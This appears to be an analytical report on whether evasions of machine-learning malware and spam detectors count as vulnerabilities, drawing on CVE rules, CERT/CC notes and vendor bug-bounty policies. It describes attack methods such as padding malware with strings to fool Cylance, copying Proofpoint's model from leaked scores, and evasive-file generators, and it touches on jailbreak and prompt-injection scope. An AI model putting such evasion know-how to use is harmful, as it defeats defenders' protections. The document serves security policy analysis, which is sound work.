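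The note lists all 29 vendors, including Cisco, as "Unknown". This is accurate for most of them, because they gave no statement. They may have disagreed with the finding, still been investigating it or already added a check. Cisco's listing is odd, because the company had confirmed that its scanner could not read the files. Perhaps CERT/CC no longer wanted to call a product "affected" by something that was not a vulnerability.

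CERT/CC did not cite rule 4.1.7, although it was in force throughout the case. CERT/CC had a reason under that rule not to assign the ID in January, because Zombie ZIP was a detection bypass and no vendor is known to have claimed to detect mislabelled archives. It instead based its decision on what an attacker could do with the file. The result would probably be the same under the 2026 rule. Trusting a false label is a specific weakness in an implementation, but under that rule it would also have to be a vulnerability. The 2004 flaw seems to qualify as one because, as CERT/CC noted, it did not require special unpacking tools.

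Another problem was that CVE-2026-0866 covered many scanners at once. Under both the 2020 rules and the current ones, products that don't share the faulty code should have separate IDs, and the 29 vendors presumably did not all use the same code to unpack ZIP files. If the finding had stood, customers would have needed to know which scanners had the flaw and which versions fixed it. They could not have learned either from one shared record with no confirmed fixes.

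### The two rules applied to Cylance and Proofpoint

The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus has no CVE ID, while the copying of Proofpoint's spam model has one. The detection rule did not exist when either decision was made, and the CVE Program forbids applying new rules to old records. But enough is known about both cases to make them useful for trying out the rules.

Under the 2024 rule alone, the Cylance bypass should not qualify for a CVE number. The rule's exception requires an explicit claim, and Cylance promoted its product as able to detect malware in general. It is not known to have promised to catch any specific pattern that the product then missed. Any antivirus product implicitly claims to detect well-known malware, but the exception does not cover implicit claims. The researchers had also altered the malware, so the files differed from those the product already recognized.

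Under the 2026 rule alone, the case is less clear-cut. The bypass worked on most of the test files, but the product detected the same files before the researchers added text to them, so calling the detection technique "fundamentally ineffective" would be an exaggeration. The better argument is that the implementation had a specific vulnerability, beyond the general tendency of models to make mistakes. The product gave certain strings too much influence, even in text that Windows never used, and Cylance could identify and remove the features responsible. But the strings had too much influence because of how Cylance had trained the model, and such errors make learned detection inherently imperfect.

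Cylance's own statement might be enough to qualify the bypass for an ID, because the company called it a vulnerability and announced that it had "fully remediated" it. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should have agreed, and if they were still unsure, they should have assigned an ID. The bypass would also pass the test that Zombie ZIP failed, because the altered malware ran on an ordinary computer without any special program. A CNA would therefore have had good grounds to assign an ID under either version.

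The Proofpoint record combines two findings that the rules treat differently. One is that the product revealed its spam scores to strangers. This is a small loss of confidentiality and involves no bypass, so the general definition of a vulnerability covers it and the rule on detection doesn't apply. CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, so the case for an ID is even stronger if the product exposed the scores by default.

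Using the copied model to write emails that the filter would let through, on the other hand, is an evasion. It would not qualify for a CVE ID under either version of the rule, because Proofpoint is not known to have claimed to detect any specific wording, and a spam filter is still useful even if some well-written messages can get past it.

| Finding | Actual outcome | 2024 detection rule alone | 2026 detection rule alone | With the other rules |
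|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | no ID | no ID | arguable | ID, because the vendor called it a vulnerability |
| Proofpoint's exposed scores | ID | rule does not apply | rule does not apply | ID |
| Emails written with the copied model | included in the same record | no ID | probably no ID | probably no ID |

The leak therefore makes Proofpoint's CVE ID defensible under all the rules. The ID's description is mainly about writing emails that score better, but someone applying the current rules would write it about the leak.

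The Cylance bypass's lack of a CVE ID is harder to explain. VulDB dates version 2.0 of the rules from January 2018, so that version applied at the time, and CERT/CC gives no reason for the missing number in its note on the bypass. Perhaps nobody wanted one. Skylight's researchers did not consider their finding a software vulnerability, so they had little reason to ask, and Cylance was telling customers that they would receive the fix automatically.

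## Is an evasion of a learned detector a product vulnerability?

A CNA can apply the CVE rules without deciding what kind of fault an evasion is. CERT/CC described flaws in Cylance's product in August 2019, but in March 2020 it described a vulnerability in the method used to train most neural networks. The difference matters in practice because a vendor can repair its own product, but a training method has no owner to repair it.

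People who call an evasion a product vulnerability argue that the product exists to stop malicious input and that an attacker can defeat it repeatedly with little effort. Customers are then exposed and may need to act. They conclude that the evasion is an exploitable weakness in the product, and therefore a vulnerability.

Opponents of classifying evasions as vulnerabilities argue that no detector promises to catch everything and that missing a file does not breach a security boundary. They also argue that the weakness is inherent in machine learning, so no patch can remove it, and that assigning every miss an identifier would overwhelm the vulnerability catalogue.

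### An exploitable weakness

Whether something is a vulnerability depends partly on its surroundings. Spring and colleagues repeat an argument that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before there were airplanes. The developer of a program that sorts holiday photos could fairly say that nobody expected hostile photos, but a security vendor can't, because security tools receive hostile input as part of their intended work, as CERT/CC pointed out in VU#425163, its 2020 note on machine learning.

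Only some evasions let an attacker defeat the product repeatedly with little effort. Skylight's researchers only had to paste text onto the end of malware, while Outflank needed three months to train a model that could sometimes evade Microsoft Defender. CERT/CC estimated that fooling a model takes anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Since the premise is true of only some evasions, the argument can't show that evasions in general are vulnerabilities.

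Customers also need to act on some bypasses more than others. Cylance's customers could turn on memory protection and check that they had received the new agent. A customer who learns only that neural networks can be fooled has nothing to check or install. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes testing whether a CVE ID would help users identify and remedy a problem with one particular model or only restate an attack that works on all models. The Cylance finding passes because it concerned particular strings, one company's products and a fix with a date.

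The last step of the argument is the weakest. In security catalogues, a weakness is a kind of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and a vulnerability is a case of that mistake in a particular product. To establish a vulnerability, a researcher has to show that the product contains the mistake, for instance that version 5 lets text that Windows ignores outweigh the malicious code. Showing that someone fooled the detector once isn't enough, because that is true of every detector.

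There is also a practical argument for calling an evasion a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* argues that too many organisations adopting machine learning are unaware that attackers can deceive it. It argues that existing vulnerability disclosure policies would make them more aware. This is a good reason to publish evasions but a weaker reason to give them CVE IDs, since CERT/CC warned Cylance's customers without a CVE ID.

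### Promises and boundaries

A vendor may promise, at least implicitly, to limit how much gets past its detector, even though no vendor promises to catch everything. Spring and colleagues suggest that acceptable rates of misses and false alarms might count as a security policy. An attacker would then violate the policy by sending the detector inputs that would otherwise be rare. They concede that security analysts find probabilistic policies hard to reason about.

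Suppose a vendor advertises that its product catches 99% of malware, and it does catch that share of the malicious files that testers collect. An attacker then finds an alteration that gets 85% of malicious files past it. The vendor's figure is still correct, because files altered in this way were rare in the test. But customers bought the product for protection against attackers, who choose which files to send. Customers can learn very little from an average over past malware about how well the product will stop an attacker who sends only altered files.

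The claim that a miss crosses no security boundary is stronger. When an antivirus program passes a malicious file, the file gains no new rights. It can do whatever the user is allowed to do, as it could on a computer without antivirus software. A login system is different because the model's verdict grants access. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that could let an attacker with local access use altered input to pass as someone else. Windows Hello is a learned recogniser that customers rely on to separate one person's account from another's, so the flaw easily fits the ordinary idea of a vulnerability.

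Mail gateways and network filters are harder to classify. They sit at the edge of a company's network, and the administrator sets them up to hold certain things back. GCVE's *CWE-1039* lists a 2023 flaw in Snort, an engine that inspects network traffic in several Cisco products. The record describes the harm as a bypass of "the configured policies", which implies that the product must enforce the customer's settings. If that bypass counts as a vulnerability, an email that gets past a learned filter set to quarantine such messages might count too. The argument about boundaries therefore works well for antivirus software on a personal computer but less well for a gateway.

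### Algorithm, model or product

The claim that the weakness belongs to the method has the most technical support, much of it from CERT/CC. Its vulnerability note VU#425163 concerns neural networks trained, as most are, by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, given enough effort.

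The note also gives a formal definition. Let *f* be the trained model and *x* an input to which it gives the label *y*. An attacker can find another input, *x′*, such that

*f*(*x′*) = *y′*, with *y′* ≠ *y* and the distance between *x* and *x′* less than *ε*

where *ε* is a limit on how much the attacker may change. CERT/CC calls this limit "arbitrary", which can't mean that any limit will do. In the invented detector described earlier, the malicious file scored 6, the product blocked anything that scored 5 or more, and each added phrase took off half a point. Two phrases bring the score to exactly 5 and the product still blocks the file. Three bring it to 4.5 and the file passes. An attacker limited to two phrases would fail.

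But malware authors rarely have such a limit, because someone who can write to a file can usually change it as much as they like. Spring and colleagues criticise research on small changes for this reason. Skylight's researchers added long runs of text, so their bypass fits CERT/CC's plain-language description of the problem better than its mathematical one, which was designed for photographs and sound recordings, where a large change would be noticeable.

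CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. It recommended training models on altered examples, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and using other defences alongside the model. The note named no vendors because it did not describe any particular product.

Seven months later, three of the four people who wrote the note published a longer analysis with April Galyardt. This is the paper by Spring and colleagues, and it examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. It considers assigning the ID first to the algorithm and then to the trained model.

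There is a precedent for assigning a CVE ID to an algorithm such as gradient descent. MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, has one because people can construct two files with the same fingerprint. The rules in force in 2020 called for a single ID when nobody could use a specification securely, and Spring and colleagues concluded that gradient descent qualified under a literal reading. But developers could replace MD5 with a better method, whereas gradient descent has no comparable replacement.

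Gradient descent also received an odd severity score of 10.0, the maximum, even with confidentiality left out. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and the same ID would cover a self-driving car that an attacker forces into another lane. A spam filter trained by gradient descent would share that ID and score.

Their example for the trained model was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models. They named this hypothetical flaw CVE-tee. A trained model has a version and may stay in use for years, so they considered it "fairly clearly a product". An ID for a model also allows more specific advice than an ID for an algorithm. For example, the owner of a building could switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is much harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model known at the time could be fooled by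 an attacker who understood its defences, so every published model would have an open ID from the day of its release.

Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. Some of them, and some analysts at CERT/CC, preferred to treat the problem as a category of weakness. They were concerned that nobody owns an algorithm, that attackers can't reach every model, and that many organisations require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE ID. US government agencies generally understand "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE IDs. An ID for gradient descent would have required these agencies to fix something they could not fix.

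The 2019 note on Cylance combines the two views. CERT/CC attributed the flaws to Cylance's product, named the company as affected and told customers about a patch. It also called the bypass an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, expected no easy solution, and warned that Skylight's method would probably reveal exploitable features in other vendors' products. These statements are compatible. Buffer overflows are also a weakness that no single patch can remove from all software, but an overflow found in a particular browser still gets its own ID.

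The comparison is limited because a programmer can remove a memory error completely, whereas Cylance could only make similar bypasses harder to find. This difference is a reason to expect partial repairs, but it doesn't show that the product had nothing wrong with it.

NVIDIA reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It argues that a model that misclassifies an altered input is applying its weights as trained, and that the fault lies in the application that failed to detect or limit hostile queries. It compares the model to a database that answers every query, including malicious ones the website should have blocked. This division of responsibility suits NVIDIA, which publishes models, but the reasoning is sound for an image classifier inside a larger program. In an antivirus product, however, the application's job is to detect hostile input, so under NVIDIA's argument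 the CVE ID would go to the vendor's antivirus product rather than to the file of weights.

CERT/CC's later publications also vary in scope. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers several companies' chatbots in one note, much as VU#425163 covers all neural networks of one kind. Twelve days later, CERT/CC published a note on a filter bypass in one product, Radware's cloud firewall for websites. In 2026 it withdrew its finding on mislabelled ZIP archives because the trick crossed no security boundary.

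However, CERT/CC has become more ready to handle reports about AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a site where anyone can report an AI flaw, which then sends the report to CERT/CC and other recipients. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that houses CERT/CC, said that CERT/CC staff could issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for such flaws and check whether other vendors' products shared them. In 2020, CERT/CC analysts had doubted whether an ID was the right tool for a weakness that many products share. McIlvenny didn't say in her statement which AI flaws would qualify.

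### How many records there would be

The catalogue of security flaws is already growing fast. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

Whether evasions would overwhelm the system for numbering vulnerabilities depends on what gets a number. If every missed file got one, they would. The research model that Joyce and colleagues tested missed nearly 17,000 malicious files in one test set, about a sixth of the number of vulnerabilities recorded in a ten-and-a-half-month period. A program like Outflank's could produce more such files each time it ran.

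Hardly anyone proposes giving every missed file its own ID, though. Spring and colleagues expected IDs for trained models to add no more than several hundred records a year. If that means 500, it would have been 2.5% of the roughly 20,000 IDs assigned in 2019 and would be less than 0.5% of the 2026 total. The estimate is old, and companies now release far more models, but even ten times as many records would be under 5% of the 2026 total. Volume is a good reason not to number individual misses, but it is a poor reason to refuse IDs for methods that defeat a particular product.

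The main reason to leave most evasions out of the catalogue is that their records would be no use to anyone. Uninformative records also become more of a nuisance as the catalogue grows, because people have to read each one to find out that they can do nothing about it.

### CWE-1039

The category that CERT/CC's analysts preferred, *CWE-1039*, had existed since 2018, when MITRE added it to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs but do not properly handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. MITRE lists "automated cyber defense" among the technologies affected, along with speech recognition, image recognition and chatbots.

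The entry supports part of each argument. MITRE writes that when a product uses such classifications for security decisions, any mistake "can introduce a vulnerability". This suggests that security catalogues should cover wrong verdicts from malware detectors. But a CWE entry describes a kind of mistake and doesn't establish that a particular product made it. The definition also depends on the word "properly", which MITRE gives no way to measure. If a detector correctly classifies 80% of altered files, the entry doesn't establish whether it handles them properly.

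Its list of mitigations is more concrete and includes training on altered examples, combining several models, passing doubtful cases to a person, and giving out less detailed results so that attackers learn less from each query. The last measure would prevent exposures like that of Proofpoint's spam scores.

Few people use the label. A tracking page, also titled *CWE-1039*, counted three CVE records under it in mid-2026. One concerns a program called Aidex, in which a logged-in user could list other people's credentials, a flaw unrelated to malware detection. The Snort flaw also fits the label poorly, because Snort relies mainly on handwritten rules. MITRE permits the label only after careful review. It notes that the entry is broad and has no narrower entries beneath it, and suggests that this might reflect a lack of research into classifying such weaknesses.

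The Proofpoint record may show the same difficulty. NIST classified that flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", one of the two broader classes that include CWE-1039, so the analyst may have been thinking of misled models but chosen the more general label.

Counting CWE-1039 labels is therefore a poor way to estimate how many evasions have CVE IDs. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) instead used AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those about attacks on models.

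### ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database

Some people want evasions recorded outside CVE. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) places evasion outside the scope of catalogues such as CVE and calls for a modernised way to share information about it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a separate disclosure process for what it calls algorithmic flaws. Two public registers already contain the Cylance and Proofpoint cases.

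MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies break each attack into steps, name the attacker and the target, and distinguish research exercises from real incidents. The Proofpoint case describes how researchers discovered scores in email headers, trained a copy of the system, and wrote emails that the live system scored well. A defender can learn from these steps where to interrupt such an attack. The CVE record for the same finding contains much less of this detail.

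ATLAS also includes attacks that would probably never be listed in CVE. Palo Alto Networks' researchers attacked their company's detector, which identifies web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. They developed the attack on a public model that recognised more than 70% of the addresses from each of 16 malware families. Inserting one string into each address brought detection below 25% for all 16, and the altered addresses also evaded the company's detector. Kaspersky's researchers similarly attacked one of their company's antivirus models, and most of their altered files evaded it.

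The case studies have no fields for the affected version, the severity, the repair or the vendor's reply. Some recent ones mention a repair in the text. One from July 2026 gives the version of Anthropic's Claude Code that fixed a flaw and its release date. The Cylance case study does not mention a repair. It calls the bypass universal without noting that BlackBerry denied this. Its two references are Skylight's post and statements by Skylight's chief executive. It also dates the case to 7 September 2019, seven weeks after Skylight published the bypass.

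MITRE's explanation of the cause is more troubling. According to the case study, the bypass worked because a secondary model overrode the main one. Skylight's researchers thought they had little chance of triggering that override and suspected the main model's training instead. If a vendor with a similar design relied on the case study, it might remove the override and leave the actual weakness in place.

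The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) took its Cylance entry from ATLAS in 2023, so the entry is not an independent account. AVID adds a category (adversarial example) and the stage at which the problem arises (deployment). The entry leaves the developer's name blank and lists the two product names as the deployer. It gives no severity, affected version or repair, so a customer could not use it to tell whether a computer was still at risk.

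Many of AVID's newer entries come from CVE. For example, it lists several bypasses of picklescan that have CVE IDs. Picklescan uses handwritten rules to check saved AI models for hidden malicious code, so its developers can usually stop a bypass by adding the missing case and releasing a new version. Evasions of learned detectors have no such clear fix, and registers outside CVE are most needed for these cases. Those registers currently describe the attack well but the vendor's response poorly.

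### Five hard cases

The two arguments are decisive only in extreme cases. Five properties of a finding help decide the others: how much malware the method works on, how much effort each further success takes, whether the method keeps working, whether the vendor can fix the problem separately from other errors, and what the vendor claimed. The table describes five kinds of finding using the first four properties and gives the answer that seems most reasonable for each.

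| Finding | Works on | Cost of the next success | Keeps working | Separate fix | Product vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repacked sample gets through | one file | a new search | until the vendor adds a signature | yes | no |
| One string works on most malware | most files | almost nothing | until the vendor changes the model | partly | yes |
| Leaked scores let others copy the model | not applicable | a few queries | until the vendor hides the scores | yes | yes, as a leak |
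| A bypass returns after every retraining | most files, at intervals | finding a new variation | yes | no | depends on how fast it returns |
| A generator produces new evasive files | a small share of attempts | a few dozen attempts | yes | only if the files share a trait | not without a common cause |

The table does not include the vendor's claims because they do not reliably distinguish these findings. If two companies license the same detector and advertise it differently, a string that evades one product also evades the other. It would be strange to call this a vulnerability in only one of them, although the company that promised more has more to explain to its customers.

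If someone repacks a known malicious program by compressing it in a new way and the detector passes it, that violates a policy that no malware may get through, but not a policy about error rates. If a detector catches 94.48% of malware, as Joyce and colleagues' model did, a person who tries 20 unrelated samples has about a 68% chance of finding at least one that passes, so a single success reveals almost nothing about the product. The criterion of separate fixability nevertheless suggests that the evasion is a vulnerability, since a signature stops the file within minutes and affects nothing else. Separate fixability is therefore a poor criterion by itself, because the errors that are easiest to fix individually are often the least important.

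The case for calling the Cylance bypass a vulnerability is strong. The bypass is a single string that makes the detector pass most malware. Anyone who has the string can use it on new malware without understanding the detector, and its success rate is far above any ordinary miss rate. NVIDIA's reasoning supports calling it a vulnerability more than its conclusion does. NVIDIA allows that a CVE ID may be useful when someone deliberately trains a hidden trigger into a model, because the result is specific to that model and anyone can reproduce it. The Cylance bypass is also specific to one company's detector and reproducible by anyone, though nobody created the weakness on purpose.

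In the Palo Alto Networks exercise, the same technique worked on a public research model and a commercial product. When one technique defeats many detectors that share no code or training data, a weakness class describes the cause better than an ID for each product, even if the technique's generality across malware is a reason to assign those IDs. Customers would still need to know which products it defeated.

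The definitions agree most closely on leaked scores, because a leak doesn't depend on a wrong verdict and the vendor can stop it without changing the model. NVIDIA likewise treats overly detailed output as a fault in the application. A verdict of spam or not spam gives an attacker at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Proofpoint's scores generally ran from 1 to 999, according to the ATLAS case study, so each could give up to about ten bits.

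If a vendor hides the scores and attackers still copy the model from verdicts alone, the remaining weakness is a property of the method rather than a product vulnerability. An email filter has to deliver or block each message, and a sender who also controls a mailbox behind the filter can see which it did. The vendor can limit the number of queries but can't stop giving verdicts.

**A bypass that returns after every retraining.** If exactly the same files pass again, the vendor has simply failed to test the new model against the old reports, and customers can reasonably call that a defect. More often the attacker has to find new text or a new arrangement. The repairs are then real but temporary, and the important comparison is between the time an attacker needs to find a new variation, *d*, and the time between retrainings, *T*. If the attacker starts work as soon as each new model appears,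 the share of time for which the bypass works is

exposure = 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if *d* is longer than *T*

Cylance normally retrained about every six months. An attacker who needed two days to adapt would have a working bypass for 178 out of 180 days, or 99% of the time. Monthly retraining would reduce that to 93%. If adapting took 45 days, an attacker facing monthly retraining would never have a working bypass.

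A bypass that returns within two days seems to be a vulnerability if judged by cost and repeatability, but a weakness in the method if judged by whether it can be fixed separately. A single record for the whole family, marked as mitigated but still open, would be accurate. However, organisations that must fix every known vulnerability could never close it, which is the problem that worried CERT/CC's analysts. Opening a new record after each retraining would let them close each one while the same attack continued.

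A generator of evasive files that succeeds only 8% of the time, like Outflank's, can still be effective, because its owner can test the files privately and send only those that pass. If attempts are independent, 28 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. Per-file detection rates are therefore a poor measure of protection against someone who can try as often as they like.

The generator has not necessarily found a vulnerability. It resembles the tools that researchers use to search ordinary software for errors, where the IDs go to the errors rather than the tool. If an analyst examined 200 of its successful files and found that 150 relied on the same overvalued feature, the vendor would have something specific to repair, and that feature would be a good candidate for a record. If the 200 files had nothing in common, the generator would have shown only that the detector makes mistakes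 and that a machine can now find them with little effort. Customers are equally exposed in both cases. In ordinary software, such exposure usually comes with a flaw that can be named, but a learned detector can leave customers exposed without one.

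## What bug bounties pay for and exclude

A company can decide in advance which findings its bug bounty will pay for without settling whether an evasion is a vulnerability. Several security vendors exclude missed detections. Others don't mention them, so researchers have to guess whether they qualify.

### Seven security vendors

SentinelOne, which makes software that protects company computers, has the plainest exclusion of missed detections. According to its *Report A Security Issue*, the company pays up to $8,000 for a flaw but puts "Agent Detection Misses" out of scope. It makes no exception for a method that hides most malware from detection, so a finding like Skylight's bypass of Cylance would earn nothing.

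As of April 2024, Kaspersky's *Report a vulnerability* also excluded reports of undetected malware. A copy of the policy on FireBounty, a site that collects such policies, gives an email address for sending the malware instead. This works well for a single sample, because Kaspersky can add a signature for it. But someone who emails one padded file has not necessarily told Kaspersky that padding works on other malware too.

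Kaspersky pays its largest bounty, $100,000, for an attack that intercepts network traffic and uses it to run code inside the antivirus program. This attack also ends with malware going undetected, so the result for the customer could be the same as with an evasion. Kaspersky therefore pays according to how the attacker gets past the product rather than the result.

ESET's list of exclusions is harder to interpret. As of December 2026, ESET's *Discovered a security vulnerability?* excludes "Issues that can be covered by adding a detection signature". A signature can nearly always cover the file a researcher submits, but it may not cover the bypass method. ESET also excludes "Local AV engine bypasses" without defining "local", so a bypass of a scanner on a mail server might still qualify. Another ESET page with the same title contained neither exclusion in April 2026.

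The other vendors are less explicit about whether they pay for evasions. CrowdStrike's *Report a security bug* lists many exclusions, from phishing the company's staff to missing cookie settings, but none concerns detection. Bitdefender pays for flaws that compromise users' data, crash applications or disclose sensitive information. Sophos rewards flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its products, according to *Sophos*, a page on Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme. Evasions fit these categories badly, as the scoring of Proofpoint's flaw showed, so these vendors would probably reject most of them.

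Sophos has treated security flaws and detection bypasses separately elsewhere. When MWR CyberSec (2025) assessed the security of Sophos's software for protecting computers, it looked for flaws that could harm the software or the computer, but did not assess how well the software detected malware or which techniques could bypass it.

Microsoft's bounty for its Defender products covers only certain parts of them, such as the public programming interfaces of Defender for Endpoint. It excludes flaws that affect only the local machine, which would rule out most evasions of antivirus software, although Microsoft doesn't mention such evasions. In December 2025, Microsoft announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) that its bounties would become "in scope by default", but the Defender terms still contain these exclusions.

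| Vendor | Missed detections | Published rewards |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne | excluded | up to $8,000 |
| Kaspersky (2024) | excluded; samples go to an email address | up to $100,000 |
| ESET | excluded if a signature can cover them | a "goodie bag" for product flaws |
| CrowdStrike | not stated | not stated |
| Bitdefender | not stated | from $100 |
| Sophos | not stated | up to $80,000 |
| Microsoft (Defender) | not stated | $1,250 to $20,000 |

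SentinelOne, ESET, CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, Sophos and Microsoft's Defender programme also do not mention copying a model or poisoning it (corrupting the data it learns from). A researcher could still report some such findings under a conventional category. For example, a leak of model scores like Proofpoint's might count as information disclosure, for which Microsoft's Defender programme pays between $2,000 and $12,000.

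### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft publishes separate criteria for deciding which flaws in Windows to fix. If a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for a future version.

Microsoft lists ten security boundaries, such as the separation between two users' data, and a set of security features that it intends to service. Defender's malware detection is on neither list, while Windows Hello, the biometric login discussed earlier, is among the features. Microsoft therefore promises to fix machine-learning errors that let one person into another's account, but makes no such promise for errors that let malware through.

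Microsoft also lists "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits. It reasons that bypassing one does no direct harm, because the attacker still needs another flaw or has to trick a user. The same is true of an antivirus miss. Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of these features promptly, but its bounties cover many of them. A vendor could likewise pay for useful evasions without promising to fix them by a certain date.

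### Two products switched off in 2026

Two cases from 2026 show what vendors' bounties cover and exclude in practice. In both, researchers disabled the security product before it could classify anything, so neither case concerns a model's verdict.

In June, the security company XM Cyber described how an ordinary Mac user could misuse the trust macOS gives signed programs. Mascellino (2026), in *macOS Flaw Lets Standard Users Disable EDR and MDM*, reported that the technique completely unloaded CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the program that watches each computer, and deactivated software from Kandji, which companies use to manage their Macs.

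CrowdStrike paid a bounty and added a detection, while Kandji patched its product and assigned CVE-2026-39118, according to SC Media's *macOS attack technique bypasses endpoint security tools* (2026). A CrowdStrike spokesperson told Mascellino that the technique "exploits a macOS issue". XM Cyber put more of the responsibility on developers, who could check a caller's identity with tools Apple has offered since macOS 13. Kandji's customers could look up the CVE ID. CrowdStrike's bounty indicates that it valued the report, but customers cannot learn from a payment which versions were affected.

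The second case concerned BTR.sys, a driver that Microsoft Defender uses to finish removing malware when a computer restarts. Jiří Vinopal of Check Point Research found that an attacker could direct it to delete other files, including security software. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Defender's Own Driver Can Be Weaponized to Delete Security Software* (2026) describes a demonstration that removed Defender from a fully updated Windows 11 computer with tamper protection on.

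Microsoft told Check Point that the finding did not meet its criteria for immediate servicing because the attacker must already be an administrator. Under its published criteria, administrators can disable security features anyway, and no boundary separates them from the core of Windows. Check Point agreed that the finding was "not a vulnerability in the traditional sense". Customers may still be dissatisfied, since many would expect tamper protection to help against an intruder with administrator rights. Microsoft also can't blocklist the driver without disrupting Defender, which needs it.

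The attacker's starting privileges largely explain the different outcomes. XM Cyber's technique gave a standard user power over a security product, whereas the BTR.sys technique required already having extensive power over the computer. Among other vendors, Kaspersky excludes attacks that start with administrator rights, and ESET considers them case by case.

The result of this test is unclear for evasions. An attacker usually needs no special rights to send someone an altered file, but the file gains no special rights when the detector fails to flag it.

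### What AI vendors accept

Companies that sell AI products mention attacks on models more often, though most still do not. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran a bounty programme, and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

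The researchers counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Adversarial examples, the category closest to evasion, have an acceptance rate of 80%, but this is based on only five mentions. The sample consists of AI vendors, so it does not show how makers of malware detectors treat missed files. Microsoft, which is in the sample, defines adversarial examples as inputs that cause a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A padded file that always passes might fit this definition, but Microsoft's Defender bounty terms do not refer to it.

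Vendors have a commercial reason to accept reports of model extraction. Google explained that models often contain "sensitive intellectual property", so Google loses when someone copies one. Extracting a security product's model also puts its customers at risk.

Some of the reasons vendors give for excluding other findings apply poorly to security products. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. When malware gets past an antivirus program, the attacker and the victim are different people. They are often different people in prompt injection too, which may be why more policies accept it than accept jailbreaks. Five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason, but a malware model normally gives the same file the same score until the vendor changes something.

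Seven vendors described the reported behaviour as expected, and two, including OpenAI, explained that they could not patch the problem directly. Many vendors of learned detectors could give either reason in response to a single miss.

### Why vendors do not pay for every miss

SentinelOne and ESET do not explain their exclusions, but paying for every missed file would be expensive. At the 8% success rate of Outflank's model, a thousand attempts would produce about 80 evasive files. A vendor that paid $100 for each, Bitdefender's minimum reward for an ordinary flaw, would owe $8,000, and the submitter could repeat the process.

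A vendor would also have trouble recognising duplicates. SentinelOne pays one bounty when several vulnerabilities have the same underlying cause. Its staff can check whether two reports about ordinary software lead to the same faulty code, but two files that evade a learned detector may look quite different and exploit the same overvalued feature, or look alike and exploit different ones. Finding out could cost the vendor more than the reward.

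It is also unclear when such a report is resolved. A programmer can fix a coding error and ask the researcher to test the new version, but retraining a model may stop the submitted file while leaving the method partly effective, as Google's researchers found when they retrained Magika. Whoever submitted the file could then alter it a little more and ask for a second payment.

Another concern is that the vendor would be paying people to develop malware, since a researcher needs a working harmful program that the product misses to prove an evasion. Vendors already pay for working attacks on ordinary flaws, so the objection is not decisive. But an attack on a coding error loses most of its value once customers install a patch, while a method of evasion may continue to work on competitors' products.

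The effort of checking reports matters too. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the company had paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or about 19%, to its public programme, which opened in December 2017. It also describes receiving many poor reports written with AI. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce one convincing report that turned out to be entirely fabricated.

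The work of verifying reports is a weaker reason to exclude evasions than to exclude many other findings. A vendor can automatically scan a submitted file and run it on an isolated computer to see whether it does harm, which takes much less work than setting up a customer's network to test a complicated flaw. The main difficulty is deciding which genuine evasions to pay for.

### Publication and private sale

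Critics of these exclusions argue that researchers who cannot earn a reward will publish their findings or sell them. A dispute between Thierry Zoller and Bitdefender shows how publication can happen, although the flaw was in a parser rather than a machine-learning detector. *Bitdefender Generic Malformed Archive Bypass (BZ2)* (Zoller, 2020) gives a timeline that begins in October 2019, when Zoller reported a malformed archive that the scanner could not read.

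Bitdefender confirmed the report within three days and assigned a CVE ID. One of its staff argued that the finding deserved a bounty because it was unlike an ordinary "undetected sample". In November the company decided that bypasses of this kind did not qualify for bounties "and will not be rewardable", and it withdrew three CVE IDs. Later that month it still paid for the earlier reports. By then Zoller had begun reporting outside the bounty platform, whose terms would have prevented publication. In December Bitdefender fixed one of these later findings without announcing the fix, and Zoller published the finding.

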